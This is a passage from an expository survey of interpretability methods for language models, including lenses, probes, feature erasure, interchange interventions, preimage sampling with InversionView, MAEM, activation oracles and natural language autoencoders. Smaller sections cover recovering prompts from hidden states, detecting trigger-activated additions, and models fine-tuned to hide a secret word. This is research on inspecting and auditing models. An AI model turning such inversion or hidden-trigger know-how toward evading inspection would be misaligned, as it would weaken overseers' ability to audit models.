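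*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. The table shows how often the top prediction was correct.

| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 8 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The layer where an answer seems to form depends on the lens. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model gets from "best" to its opposite, "worst". With the logit lens, the process was visible only in layers 9 to 11, and earlier layers looked like noise. With the tuned lens, it appeared six layers earlier. A claim that an answer forms at some layer therefore means only that a particular decoder can first extract it there.

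In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Around 80 percent of these early predictions changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models start with statistical guesses and refine them. But a lens trained to match the final output will predict common tokens whenever it can't extract much from the state, so the guesses may come from the lens rather than the model.

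Gupta and colleagues have stronger evidence about multiple-choice questions, because they checked it without the lens. In the lens's rankings, the permitted answers rise to the top in the first half of the network, and the choice between them comes later. The researchers took the state from which the model was about to classify a text as "positive" or "negative" and copied it into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a late one. The switch came at about the layer the lens had indicated.

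Without such a check, a lens shows only what a state encodes. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information those layers use may never appear as a top-ranked token. Belrose and colleagues tested their lens by finding the directions that most influenced its predictions and removing them from the model's states. These directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too.

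### Intermediate values in a model that reasons in hidden states

Some recent models do part of their reasoning in hidden states instead of words, so decoding is one of the few ways to follow it. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studied CODI, a training method that replaces written reasoning with a fixed number of vectors that the model feeds back to itself. Liang and Pan trained a three-layer transformer to use six such steps on a problem with a known intermediate value. Given three numbers, the model had to multiply the first two and add 1, then multiply the result by the third and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. For 7, 9 and 3, the intermediate value is 14, because 7 · 9 + 1 = 64. This value appears in neither the input nor the output, which is 14 · 3 + 1 = 43.

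The logit lens gave the correct intermediate value an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 at the six steps, compared with 0.02 for guessing. Linear probes also recovered this value at all six steps, with scores close to 1. They could not recover the third number at any of these steps, but they recovered it with a score of about 0.85 at the position that produces the answer.

The probes show that the intermediate value is available at each of the six steps, but they can't show which of the six copies the answer depends on. They therefore don't establish that the model computes the value, carries it through all six steps and then combines it with the third number.

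### From "decodable" to "relevant"

Written out in full, the argument from a successful probe to a relevant feature has five premises:

1. A probe recovers the feature from a hidden state on new inputs.
2. It can do so only because the model computed the feature and stored it there.
3. A model computes and stores only what is useful for its task.
4. If a stored feature is useful, later layers read it from that state.
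5. If later layers read a feature, changing it changes the output.

Only the first premise is an observation, and the others can be false. A flexible probe may compute the feature itself, as the high scores on random tags show. Models also store features that aren't useful. Ravichander and colleagues could decode tense from networks whose task never required it, largely because pretrained word vectors already contained it. Even if a feature is useful, the model may have finished using it in an earlier layer, or later layers may read another copy. If later layers do read the feature, its effects can still cancel and leave the output unchanged, like the two effects of email length in the example at the start.

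### Distinct prompts have distinct states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard language model gives every prompt a different final hidden state at the last token, with probability 1 over the random initial weights. Every feature of the prompt can therefore be decoded from that state in principle, whether or not the model uses it.

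The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and considers the squared distance between their last states as a function of the model's weights θ:

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Embeddings, attention, softmax and the usual smooth activation functions are all real-analytic, meaning that around every point they equal a convergent power series. Combining such functions gives another, so g is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. g is not zero everywhere, because some hand-chosen weights separate the prompts. For example, one attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first token at which they differ. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent with step sizes between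 0 and 1 has probability zero of moving the weights into such a set. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the result holds for all pairs at once.

They checked this on 100,000 prompts, which gave about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical states in any model they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

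Nikolaou and colleagues also turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the model's states. Since a position's state doesn't depend on later tokens, SIPIT tries tokens in the first position until the model produces the observed state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. It needs the states at all positions. The theorem implies that the last state alone is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work.

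The theorem treats hidden states as vectors of exact real numbers, but computers round them. Qwen2-0.5B's state has 896 numbers, so at 16 bits per number it can take at most 2 to the power of 14,336 values. The model's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so specifying one token takes about 17.2 bits. There are therefore more 833-token prompts than possible states, and some of these prompts must share a state. A search of practical size is unlikely to find such a pair by chance.

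A state therefore encodes every property of the prompt if we put no limit on the decoder, because the decoder can identify the prompt and then compute the property. It could determine whether the prompt contains a prime number of vowels, which affects hardly any output. Hewitt and Liang had already remarked that a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from a state that loses no information. So we can't distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones by whether an unlimited decoder can recover them. Two distinct states may also lie so close together that later layers treat them alike. When researchers report that a state doesn't encode a feature, they mean that a probe of a certain kind, trained on a certain amount of data, failed to find it.

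### Whether ease of recovery is a better sign

How easily a probe recovers a feature might be more informative, because attention heads and MLPs also begin by applying linear maps to the state. If a linear probe can recover a feature, the next layer could recover it too.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures ease of decoding as the number of bits needed to send the feature's values to someone who already has the hidden states. One can train a probe on the first few values, use its predictions to compress the next batch, retrain it on both, and continue. If the probe gave a value probability p, sending that value takes −log₂ p bits. When two values are equally likely and the probe has learned nothing, each takes 1 bit. A value given probability 0.9 takes only 0.15 bits. A feature that the probe learns from few examples therefore has a shorter description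 than random tags do.

But a feature can be easy to recover for reasons unrelated to the output. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last layer by adjusting an embedding until it produced the observed state, then choosing a nearby token. They recovered 66.9 percent of the prompts exactly, and 97.5 percent when they allowed more steps and checked more of the nearby tokens. Content words were almost always right, while most errors involved common function words, such as articles and prepositions. The embeddings of function words lie in crowded regions, where a search can easily settle on a neighbour, so these errors don't show that function words matter less to the model.

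### Erasing a feature

To test use directly, one can remove the feature from the hidden state and see whether performance suffers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. If a probe reads a feature along a single direction w of length 1, one can remove that direction with

h′ = h − (w·h)·w

The probe's output is then the same for every state. A new probe may still decode the feature from other directions, so Elazar and colleagues trained another probe, removed its directions too, and repeated this until new probes were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common value. They erased features from BERT's last layer and measured how well BERT then predicted the word at each position. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

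| Feature | Guessing the most common value | Probe | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After erasing the feature | After erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

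A probe could find the starts of phrases fairly well, but erasing this information did not reduce the model's accuracy, so the test gave no evidence that the model used it. Part of speech was also decodable, and erasing it reduced accuracy much more than erasing random directions did. Across the six features they tested, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between the probe's accuracy and the feature's importance, though six features are too few to rule out a correlation.

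The claim that BERT doesn't use phrase starts holds only for this layer and this task. BERT's accuracy was 94 percent because it could see the words it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked those words, erasing phrase starts reduced accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, slightly more than the random control did. Earlier layers may also have used phrase starts to compute other information that stayed in the state after the erasure.

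### Removing too much or too little

Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden state, so it is not surprising that BERT could predict almost nothing afterwards. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that the original method can fail its own control. To erase the 45 parts of speech, they had to remove 765 directions, which left an accuracy of 14.6 percent. The control, removing 765 random directions, left only 4.9 percent, so the drop in accuracy can't be used to tell whether BERT relies on parts of speech.

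LEACE, a newer method, provably removes all the information about a feature that a linear probe could use, while changing the states much less. It needed to remove only 45 directions, which lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 71.0 percent. Removing 45 random directions lowered it only to 94.0 percent. BERT's predictions therefore depend on the directions LEACE removed, but the loss is about 23 percentage points, compared with 82 in the original experiment.

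The directions that separate nouns from verbs may also contain other information about a word. To test this, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct parts of speech back to BERT as extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy rose to 96.8 percent. Elazar and colleagues found that the same treatment improves an undamaged BERT by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery would mean about 97 or 98 percent, not the original 94.1 percent. The result comes close to that, which suggests that the erasure removed little else that matters, although retraining may have compensated for some of the damage.

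Erasure can also remove too little. LEACE leaves information that only a nonlinear decoder can find, and later layers may be able to use it because they are nonlinear. Given the injectivity theorem, some trace of the feature will nearly always survive. If performance doesn't change, the model may not use the feature, or it may use what remains. The second explanation is less likely for phrase starts than it would be if the erasure were in a middle layer, because only BERT's small output network comes after the point of erasure.

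*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses erasure to test whether probes and models rely on the same information. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden states behind true-or-false answers into features, then ranks the features by how closely they align with a probe's weights and by how strongly they affect the model's preference for "true" or "false". Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed the model's answer substantially more often than removing the same number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe. Many of the features with high weights in the probe therefore had little effect on the model's answer.

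### Swapping a feature's value

Erasing a feature tests only whether performance gets worse, which almost any damage can cause. Swapping the feature's value is a more specific test. In this method, called an interchange intervention, one takes the value from a second input, puts it into the run on the first, and checks whether the output becomes what that value implies. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind it, in which a network implements an algorithm if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as changing the matching parts of the network.

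Suppose we hypothesize that a network adds 2, 3 and 4 by first computing 2 + 3 = 5. To test this, we replace the hidden value for 5 with the corresponding value from another input, whose first two numbers add up to 11. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 9 to 11 + 4 = 15. In the small network described at the start, the output would stay at 9, so the hypothesis would fail for that hidden value.

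In a large model, a feature seldom has a hidden number of its own. Grant and colleagues give the general form of the swap, which first maps the state to new coordinates:

ĥ = φ⁻¹((I − D)·φ(h) + D·φ(h_source))

The function φ, called an alignment map, separates the feature from everything else, and φ⁻¹ is its inverse. I is the identity matrix, and D has ones on its diagonal for the coordinates that hold the feature and zeros everywhere else. The formula takes the feature from the second input's state and keeps the rest of the first input's state. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a linear φ by gradient descent so that as many swaps as possible produce the predicted output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output on new pairs of inputs.

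One can instead take the direction from a probe, but the kind of probe matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that ordinary least-squares probes can decode a feature well yet give directions that fail when used for swaps. As in the example of the two numbers, such a probe may rely on coordinates that only help it cancel noise. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave directions along which the states vary a lot. These directions mostly passed the test when the researchers chose the penalty by its performance on swaps, and they were close to those DAS found.

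Liang and Pan used swaps to find out which of the six copies of the intermediate value mattered. They paired problems with the same third number but different intermediate values and answers, then copied the whole state at one position from the second problem into the first. The answers had to differ because a swap between problems with the same answer should change nothing. For example, if the third number is 10, intermediate values of 14 and 19 both lead to the answer 41. In a separate experiment, they allowed the answer position to attend to only one of the states that follow the input.

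| State | Answer becomes the second problem's after a swap | Accuracy when only this state is readable |
|---|---|---|
| Just before step 1 | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Step 6 | 0% | 28% |

Probes could decode the value at all these steps, but only the early swaps changed the answer as predicted. The last column helps explain why. The answer position can hardly use the state just before step 1, but swapping that state has the largest effect because all six steps build on it. The state at step 5 contains a copy that the answer position can use, since the model got 47 percent of its answers right with that state alone. Swapping it changes almost nothing because steps 1 to 4 still supply the original value. So the late copies are redundant, and a failed swap at one step doesn't show that the value is irrelevant. Swapping the states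 at steps 3 to 6 together would show whether they contribute anything when steps 1 and 2 are left unchanged.

Swaps need controls too. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied unfinished sentences, such as one where Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone. The next word should be "Mary", but early in training Pythia 160M prefers "John". Replacing the state at the second "John" with the state from a sentence that has a different name in that position raised the logit for "Mary" relative to "John" by 0.953. A random vector of the same length raised it by 0.920, so nearly all of the effect came from disrupting the state rather than from the new name.

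Dahiya and Blondin got a clearer result from a narrower swap. They selected the attention heads that seemed to favour the repeated name and changed only the information those heads read at the name's first mention. The heads' contribution then shifted towards the substituted name, which random disruption would not explain.

A swap can also show that a state affects which candidate answer a model mentions next, yet give no sign that it affects the final decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines Qwen3.5-4B as it discusses several candidate answers. Just before the model mentioned candidate B, the researchers replaced its state at layer 20 with one from just before it mentioned candidate C. The model then mentioned C in 70.0 percent of cases. When the replacement came from another mention of B, the model still mentioned B in 98.2 percent of cases. Yet the final answer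 changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without a swap. The paper adds that it set no limit in advance for how small an effect would count as none, so this isn't an equivalence test.

### Mappings that fit any hypothesis

Whether a swap succeeds depends on the alignment map φ, and a sufficiently flexible map can make any hypothesis succeed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if φ can be any reversible function. One assumption is that different inputs give different hidden states, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for language models.

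The three-number example shows roughly how this can work. Given a state, φ can identify the input, add the first two numbers itself, and store the sum in a separate coordinate. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can map the changed coordinates to a state from which the network outputs what the hypothesis predicts. The swap then succeeds even if the network never computes the partial sum, just as a large MLP probe can succeed on random tags.

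Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, flexible maps reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy in untrained language models with random weights.

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which can't do this much computing on their own. That excludes the trivial successes, but it assumes the model stores its features linearly, and there is good evidence that models store some features nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because linear maps may miss features that the model uses, and success with an unrestricted map is no evidence that the model uses a feature.

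A partial solution is to test the map against a control, as with a probe. If the same kind of map works equally well on an untrained copy of the network, its success is not evidence of what the network learned. The map's complexity is also informative. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough to reach perfect accuracy as training progressed, which suggests that training organises the states in a way that fits the algorithm.

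### States that no input produces

Both erasure and swapping can create off-distribution states. In the earlier example of singular nouns near −4 and plural nouns near 4, erasure gives every noun a value of 0, which no noun has naturally. A drop in performance might come from this unusual state rather than the missing information. Removing random directions is only a partial control, because it may produce a less unusual state than erasing the feature does.

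To limit this problem, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training loss that keeps the swapped states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this made the swapped states more natural without reducing the accuracy of the swaps. In small artificial tasks, applying the term only to the directions that carry the feature also improved accuracy on swaps unlike those in training. Grant and colleagues don't present this as a complete solution. A state can be close to natural ones by a simple measure and still trigger unusual activity, as Liu and Chen's hidden pathways did.

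Copying a whole state, as Liang and Pan did, avoids part of the problem because the copied state comes from an ordinary run, and only its combination with the other positions is new. But a whole state carries every feature of the second input, not just the one under test. Swapping a few directions isolates the feature better, though it is more likely to create a state that the model would never produce.

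## Finding the inputs that a hidden state cannot tell apart

A probe or a swap tests only a feature that someone has already thought of. An alternative is to start from a hidden state and look for its preimage, which is the set of all inputs that lead to it. If the preimage of a state in the email sorter contains emails from many senders, but only ones with a deadline today, the state encodes that the deadline is today but not who sent the email.

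Taken literally, this doesn't work for language models. Different prompts almost always have different states, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, so an exact preimage contains a single prompt and shows nothing about what the state has lost. Huang and colleagues therefore built their method, InversionView, on the ε-preimage, which includes every input whose state is nearly the same:

B = {x in X : D(f(x), f(x₀)) ≤ ε}

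Here x₀ is the input under study, f(x) is the hidden state at a chosen place in the model, D is a distance, ε is a threshold, and X is the set of inputs under consideration.

Suppose the email sorter's state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the deadline is today and 0 otherwise, and the second is the number of words divided by 100,000. A 200-word email with a deadline today has the state (1, 0.002). Its exact preimage contains only 200-word emails with a deadline today. With ε = 0.1, the preimage contains all emails of up to 10,200 words with a deadline today, and none with a later deadline. At this threshold, we can tell from the state whether the deadline is today, but not whether the email has 200 words or 10,000.

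If a feature has the same value throughout the preimage, every input with a different value has a state more than ε from the original state. Otherwise, some inputs with a different value have states within ε of it. Using this threshold assumes that later layers can read a large difference between states more easily than a tiny one.

The idea of sampling from a preimage comes partly from work on images. Earlier methods reconstructed a single image from each state. This image averaged over the possibilities, so it was blurry where the state had lost detail. In *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019) instead trained a model to generate many images from the same state. For small photographs, samples from a classifier's first layer were almost identical to the original. Samples from its third layer varied much more but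 kept the colours and structure of the objects. For handwritten digits, even the final scores of a 99.6 percent accurate classifier preserved the style and slant of the writing.

### How InversionView samples a preimage

The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so one can't usually check them all. InversionView trains a second model, the decoder, to propose likely members:

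1. Run the original model on many inputs and save each input with its hidden states.
2. Train the decoder to write the input, token by token, when given one of these states and a label for the place it came from.
3. Give the decoder the state under study and let it write many inputs. Add noise to the state and sample less likely tokens too, because training rewards the decoder for reproducing only the original input.
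4. Run every proposed input through the original model, measure how far its state is from the one under study, and keep those within ε.
5. Look for what the remaining inputs have in common, and compare them with the ones just outside.

A decoder's output depends on its own architecture and training data as well as on the state, as *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) points out. Step 4 removes any proposal outside the preimage, but it can't add members that the decoder never proposes. If the decoder were trained mostly on emails about invoices, all its samples might mention invoices even if the state no longer encoded the topic.

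### Counting letters

Huang and colleagues first tried the method on the small transformer that counts letters. It has two layers with one attention head each, and each of its states is a vector of 64 numbers. Given a string such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it has to predict 8, the number of times the letter after the bar occurs before it. Each string contains three different letters, each occurring one to nine times. The researchers trained the model on three quarters of 1.56 million strings, and it predicted the correct count for 99.53 percent of the rest. They divided the distance between two states by the length of the original state vector and set ε to 0.1.

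In the first layer, the letter after the bar attends to its earlier copies. For one string in which "a" occurred seven times, the preimage after attention contained only strings with "a" after the bar, but some had a count of eight, at a distance of 0.065. The MLP in the same layer then made this rough count more precise. After the MLP, sampled strings with seven copies were between 0.006 and 0.016 away, while the nearest with a different count was 0.158 away.

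In the second layer, the colon attends to the letter after the bar and copies information from it. For a string with five copies of "m", every sample within 0.1 also had a count of five, but in many of them the counted letter was different, such as "t", "h" or "z". The nearest sample with a count of six was 0.124 away. Some trace of the letter remained, since "m" and "t" were the only counted letters among the samples within about 0.035. But most of the information about which letter was counted is gone, and the model no longer needs it.

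To check this account, the researchers changed one letter before the bar so that the count changed, then patched attention outputs from the altered string into the run on the original string, one after another. Patching the first layer's output at the letter after the bar moved the model's preference to the new count, and then patching the second layer's output at the colon had almost no further effect. When they reversed the order, the patch at the colon produced the whole change and the first-layer patch added nothing. Both results are what we would expect if the count travels along a single path from the letter after the bar to the colon.

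Changing a single letter leaves the string's length unchanged, so this check couldn't reveal whether the model also uses length. When the researchers patched from random strings with different counts, the position embeddings had a noticeable effect too. Longer strings tend to have higher counts, and the model uses length as a rough clue to the count. The preimages had already suggested this, because the strings in each one were similar in length.

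### Names and sums

The second case was GPT-2 Small's ability to name the recipient in sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found 26 attention heads that contribute to this and had worked out their roles through a series of specially designed experiments. InversionView led to the same interpretation for 23 of the heads. For one head that copies the right name to the end of the sentence, Justin was the recipient in every member of a preimage. For another head, the names varied, but the giver's name always came first.

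Two of the three disagreements concerned heads that Wang and colleagues thought copied the position of the repeated name. The preimages suggested that these heads copied the name itself. Wang and colleagues had relied on where the heads attended, which doesn't show what they copy. For the third head, the inputs in the preimage had almost nothing in common. But X contained only one type of sentence, so if the head signals that type, all the inputs share the feature and no preimage can reveal it.

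The third case was a two-layer transformer that adds three-digit numbers with 98.01 percent accuracy. At the equals sign, where it predicts the first digit of the answer, three heads in the first layer preserved one or both of the hundreds digits. A fourth preserved information about the tens digits, which usually determine whether to carry 1 into the hundreds. No head reliably supplied the ones digits. The ones digits affect the first digit when the tens digits add up to 9, as in 345 + 456, where 5 + 6 carries into the tens and then into the hundreds.

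All of the model's mistakes were on sums whose tens digits add up to 9, and it got about 80 percent of these right. One sum in ten is of this kind, so a 20 percent error rate on them accounts for the model's overall error rate of 2 percent. InversionView had therefore identified a relevant feature that the model mostly failed to use, and predicted where the model would make mistakes.

The preimages also showed how the model stored the digits. In one preimage, the tens digits were always 2 and 5. In another, they were 7 and 2, 6 and 3, or 5 and 4, which all sum to 9. Looking at one digit at a time would have suggested that the state had lost the tens digits. The model seemed to store only the sum when the tens digits summed to 9, and otherwise kept the two digits distinct.

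A further example shows why attention weights can mislead. One head attended almost entirely to one tens digit, an 8, yet the other tens digit was between 4 and 8 in every member of the preimage. The head's output carried information about this second digit because a value outside that range would have changed where the head attended.

### Choosing a threshold and a distance

The interpretation of a preimage depends on ε. For the sum 550 + 737, the output of one attention head gave three different answers:

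| ε | What the members share |
|---|---|
| Below 0.009 | The first number starts with 5 and the second with 7 |
| 0.009 to just below 0.073 | The numbers start with 5 and 7, in either order |
| 0.073 to 0.146 | At least one of the numbers starts with 5 |

Huang and colleagues argue that such answers differ in detail but don't contradict one another. That is true, but a preimage should show whether the state has kept the order of the two numbers, and here the answer changes at 0.009. The researchers also chose ε after looking at the samples, so that the members had something coherent in common, and they may have seen what they hoped to see.

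Looking only at the closest inputs, without a threshold, can be worse. In the addition model, no two states at the plus sign were more than 0.0184 apart, so at ε = 0.1 the preimage contained every possible sum. But the nearest neighbours of one state all had a first number beginning with 98, as the original did, which suggests that the state had kept those digits. When the researchers replaced this state with its average, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions was less than a millionth. The model therefore did not need the digits at that position, even though a sensitive enough decoder could find them.

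The same check could help choose ε. One could patch the states of the preimage's members into the original run and raise ε until the output changes by more than some tolerance. Even then, no single threshold is likely to suit every direction, because an ordinary distance treats all directions alike. Interpolation experiments show that a small move in one direction can change the output while a larger move in another does not. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

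They also changed the distance between experiments. For GPT-2 Small, they used the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two states, because some preimages were empty when they used ordinary distance with ε = 0.1. Raising ε to 0.4 gave the same interpretations as the cosine distance did. They put the difference down to GPT-2's larger number of dimensions, but some of it is simple geometry. For two states of equal length,

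ordinary distance / length = √(2 · cosine distance)

A cosine distance of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a relative distance of 0.45. The experiments all used an ε of 0.1, which allowed states in GPT-2 to differ more than four times as much as states in the smaller models.

### Missing members and larger models

If the decoder never generates some members of a preimage, the members it does generate may share a feature by accident, and the state will seem to encode information that it doesn't. For three-digit addition, the researchers checked this directly by calculating, for eight hidden states, the probability that the decoder would generate each of the 810,000 possible inputs. No input inside a preimage had an unusually low probability. This check is impossible for ordinary text, but one can write inputs that should lie outside the preimage if the interpretation is right, and confirm that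 they do. All the counterexamples the researchers tried lay outside.

The problem became serious in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues studied only 25 attention heads and used a much larger decoder, but only 36 percent of its samples fell within the threshold during testing, compared with 89 percent for addition. They often found too few varied samples within a cosine distance of 0.1, so they raised the threshold ε to 0.25. They couldn't tell whether the preimages were that small or the decoder was missing some of their members.

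Some results were still informative. The members of one preimage shared a connection to Canada. They included "York University", which is in Toronto, and excluded "University of York", which is in England, but they mistakenly included "U of York". The model made the same mistake in its output, where Toronto was among its most likely completions of "U of York is located in".

Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, extended the method to models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their decoder is more efficient. On the sentences about giving, the average share of samples outside the threshold fell from 10.2 to 3.5 percent, and for the worst attention head from 60.5 to 31.7 percent. They also replaced the visual inspection of samples with a number, the feature consistency rate:

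FCR = average over x₀ of P(φ(x) = φ(x₀))

Here φ is a feature, such as the recipient's name, and x is a random sample from the preimage of x₀. A rate of 1 means the feature never varies within a preimage. The rate needs a baseline, because a feature that has the same value in 90 percent of inputs would score 0.82 even if the state held no information about it.

Luo and colleagues used this rate to study how Gemma-2-2B works out a task from examples, such as a few English words with their French translations. Attention outputs from around layer 13 preserved the task but not the word to translate, which appeared clearly only from layer 16. This fits an earlier finding that patching a middle-layer state into another prompt transfers the task, while patching a late-layer state transfers the specific answer. The method still works reliably only on inputs of a few dozen tokens, and someone has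 to propose the features.

A whole hidden state mixes many features, so its preimage may be hard to interpret. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) first divide the space into perpendicular subspaces and then apply InversionView to each. They look for a division in which each state has a close neighbour in every subspace. For instance, many states will nearly coincide in a subspace that holds only the previous word, but they will be more spread out in one that mixes the word with its position.

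They tested the division on five kinds of information in GPT-2 Small by patching one part at a time. If each kind has its own part, only one patch should have much effect on that kind. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all parts have equal effects and approaches 1 if a single part has all the effect. The coefficient averaged 0.71 for their division and 0.21 for a random one.

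### Writing text that activates a direction

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, start from a direction instead of an input's state. The direction might come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a real hidden state. Their model, MAEM, writes a text x that makes the original model's states point as closely as possible along the direction v:

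s(v, x) = max over positions t of cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the hidden state at position t. They started with a copy of the original model, Qwen3.6-27B, and trained it on 8 million pairs of directions and texts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for texts with a high score s. As in InversionView, anyone can check a text by running it through the original model.

The usual way to find such texts is to search a large collection. For 486 states from new documents, the best match in 10 million tokens of web text had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the state, after subtracting the mean state. A single text from MAEM averaged 0.76, and the best of eight averaged 0.82, a cosine distance of 0.18. The method can therefore find approximate members of a state's preimage in a model much larger than those InversionView could handle.

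MAEM also worked for many directions that don't come from a single state. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built directions for 334 known concepts by subtracting average states, then had another language model read eight texts and pick the right concept from ten. The model picked correctly for 95.8 percent of concepts with MAEM's texts and 61.4 percent with texts from the search. Natural language autoencoders, which describe a state in words, did about as well as MAEM, at 92.8 percent.

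A harder test used small additions to the model that made it produce certain words after a trigger. Each addition measures how far the hidden state points along one direction and adds a second direction in response, so the first direction determines which inputs activate the addition. When the trigger was a word such as "Norway", 69 percent of MAEM's texts for the first direction mentioned the word if only the better of the direction's two signs was counted, and 35 percent did across both signs. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none of the texts mentioned it.

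MAEM also failed on some of the 512 sparse autoencoder features that De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested. It activated 89 percent of them with eight attempts per feature, and 6.5 percent remained inactive even after 64 attempts. It failed on 29 percent of features related to lists and tables but only 0.1 percent of those related to topics. The researchers suggest that a single direction may not contain enough information about the context in which such a feature is active.

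InversionView looks for the range of inputs that lead to nearly the same state, whereas MAEM looks for the text that best matches a direction. One good text shows that something in it is enough to activate the direction, but not which parts matter. If all eight texts for a feature mention football, the feature might respond to football or to sport in general. MAEM's training rewards only the closest match, and its texts are less varied than those from a search. Descriptions based on MAEM's texts matched 38 percent of the new passages that activated a feature, compared with 71 percent for those based on the search, so the MAEM descriptions made the features look narrower than they were.

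## Translating hidden states into sentences

MAEM's texts show what activates a direction, but someone still has to work out what the texts have in common. Two related methods express the interpretation in words. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's hidden states. A natural language autoencoder describes a hidden state without needing a specific question, and a second model tries to rebuild the state from the description. Both methods can point to a feature that nobody had thought to probe for, but both often produce false statements.

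### Asking questions about a hidden state

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to accept another model's hidden states as part of their input. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each hidden state, and a question in ordinary English. After the oracle's second layer, its own state h at a placeholder becomes

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

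where v is the state from the model under study. The added vector has the direction of v and the length of h, so the oracle can't learn anything from the length of v.

The training set had about a million examples, with answers taken from existing texts and labels. In most examples, the oracle had to predict the tokens just before or after the ones the hidden states came from. Others were questions about the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot gets before a conversation, or yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive.

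To test whether oracles can go beyond such questions, the researchers used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle had not been trained on states from any fine-tuned model, but it named the right word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading the hidden states. The researchers note that their oracles often guess wrong and give no sign of uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, later improved the training data and fed in states from more layers, but describe the gains in capability as marginal.

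### Describing a state well enough to rebuild it

An autoencoder needs no known answers, because the hidden state itself is the target. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives a hidden state h in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
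2. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads the description. A learned linear map turns its last hidden state into an estimate ĥ.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the estimate, with all states rescaled to length 1:

L = E ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average state:

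FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

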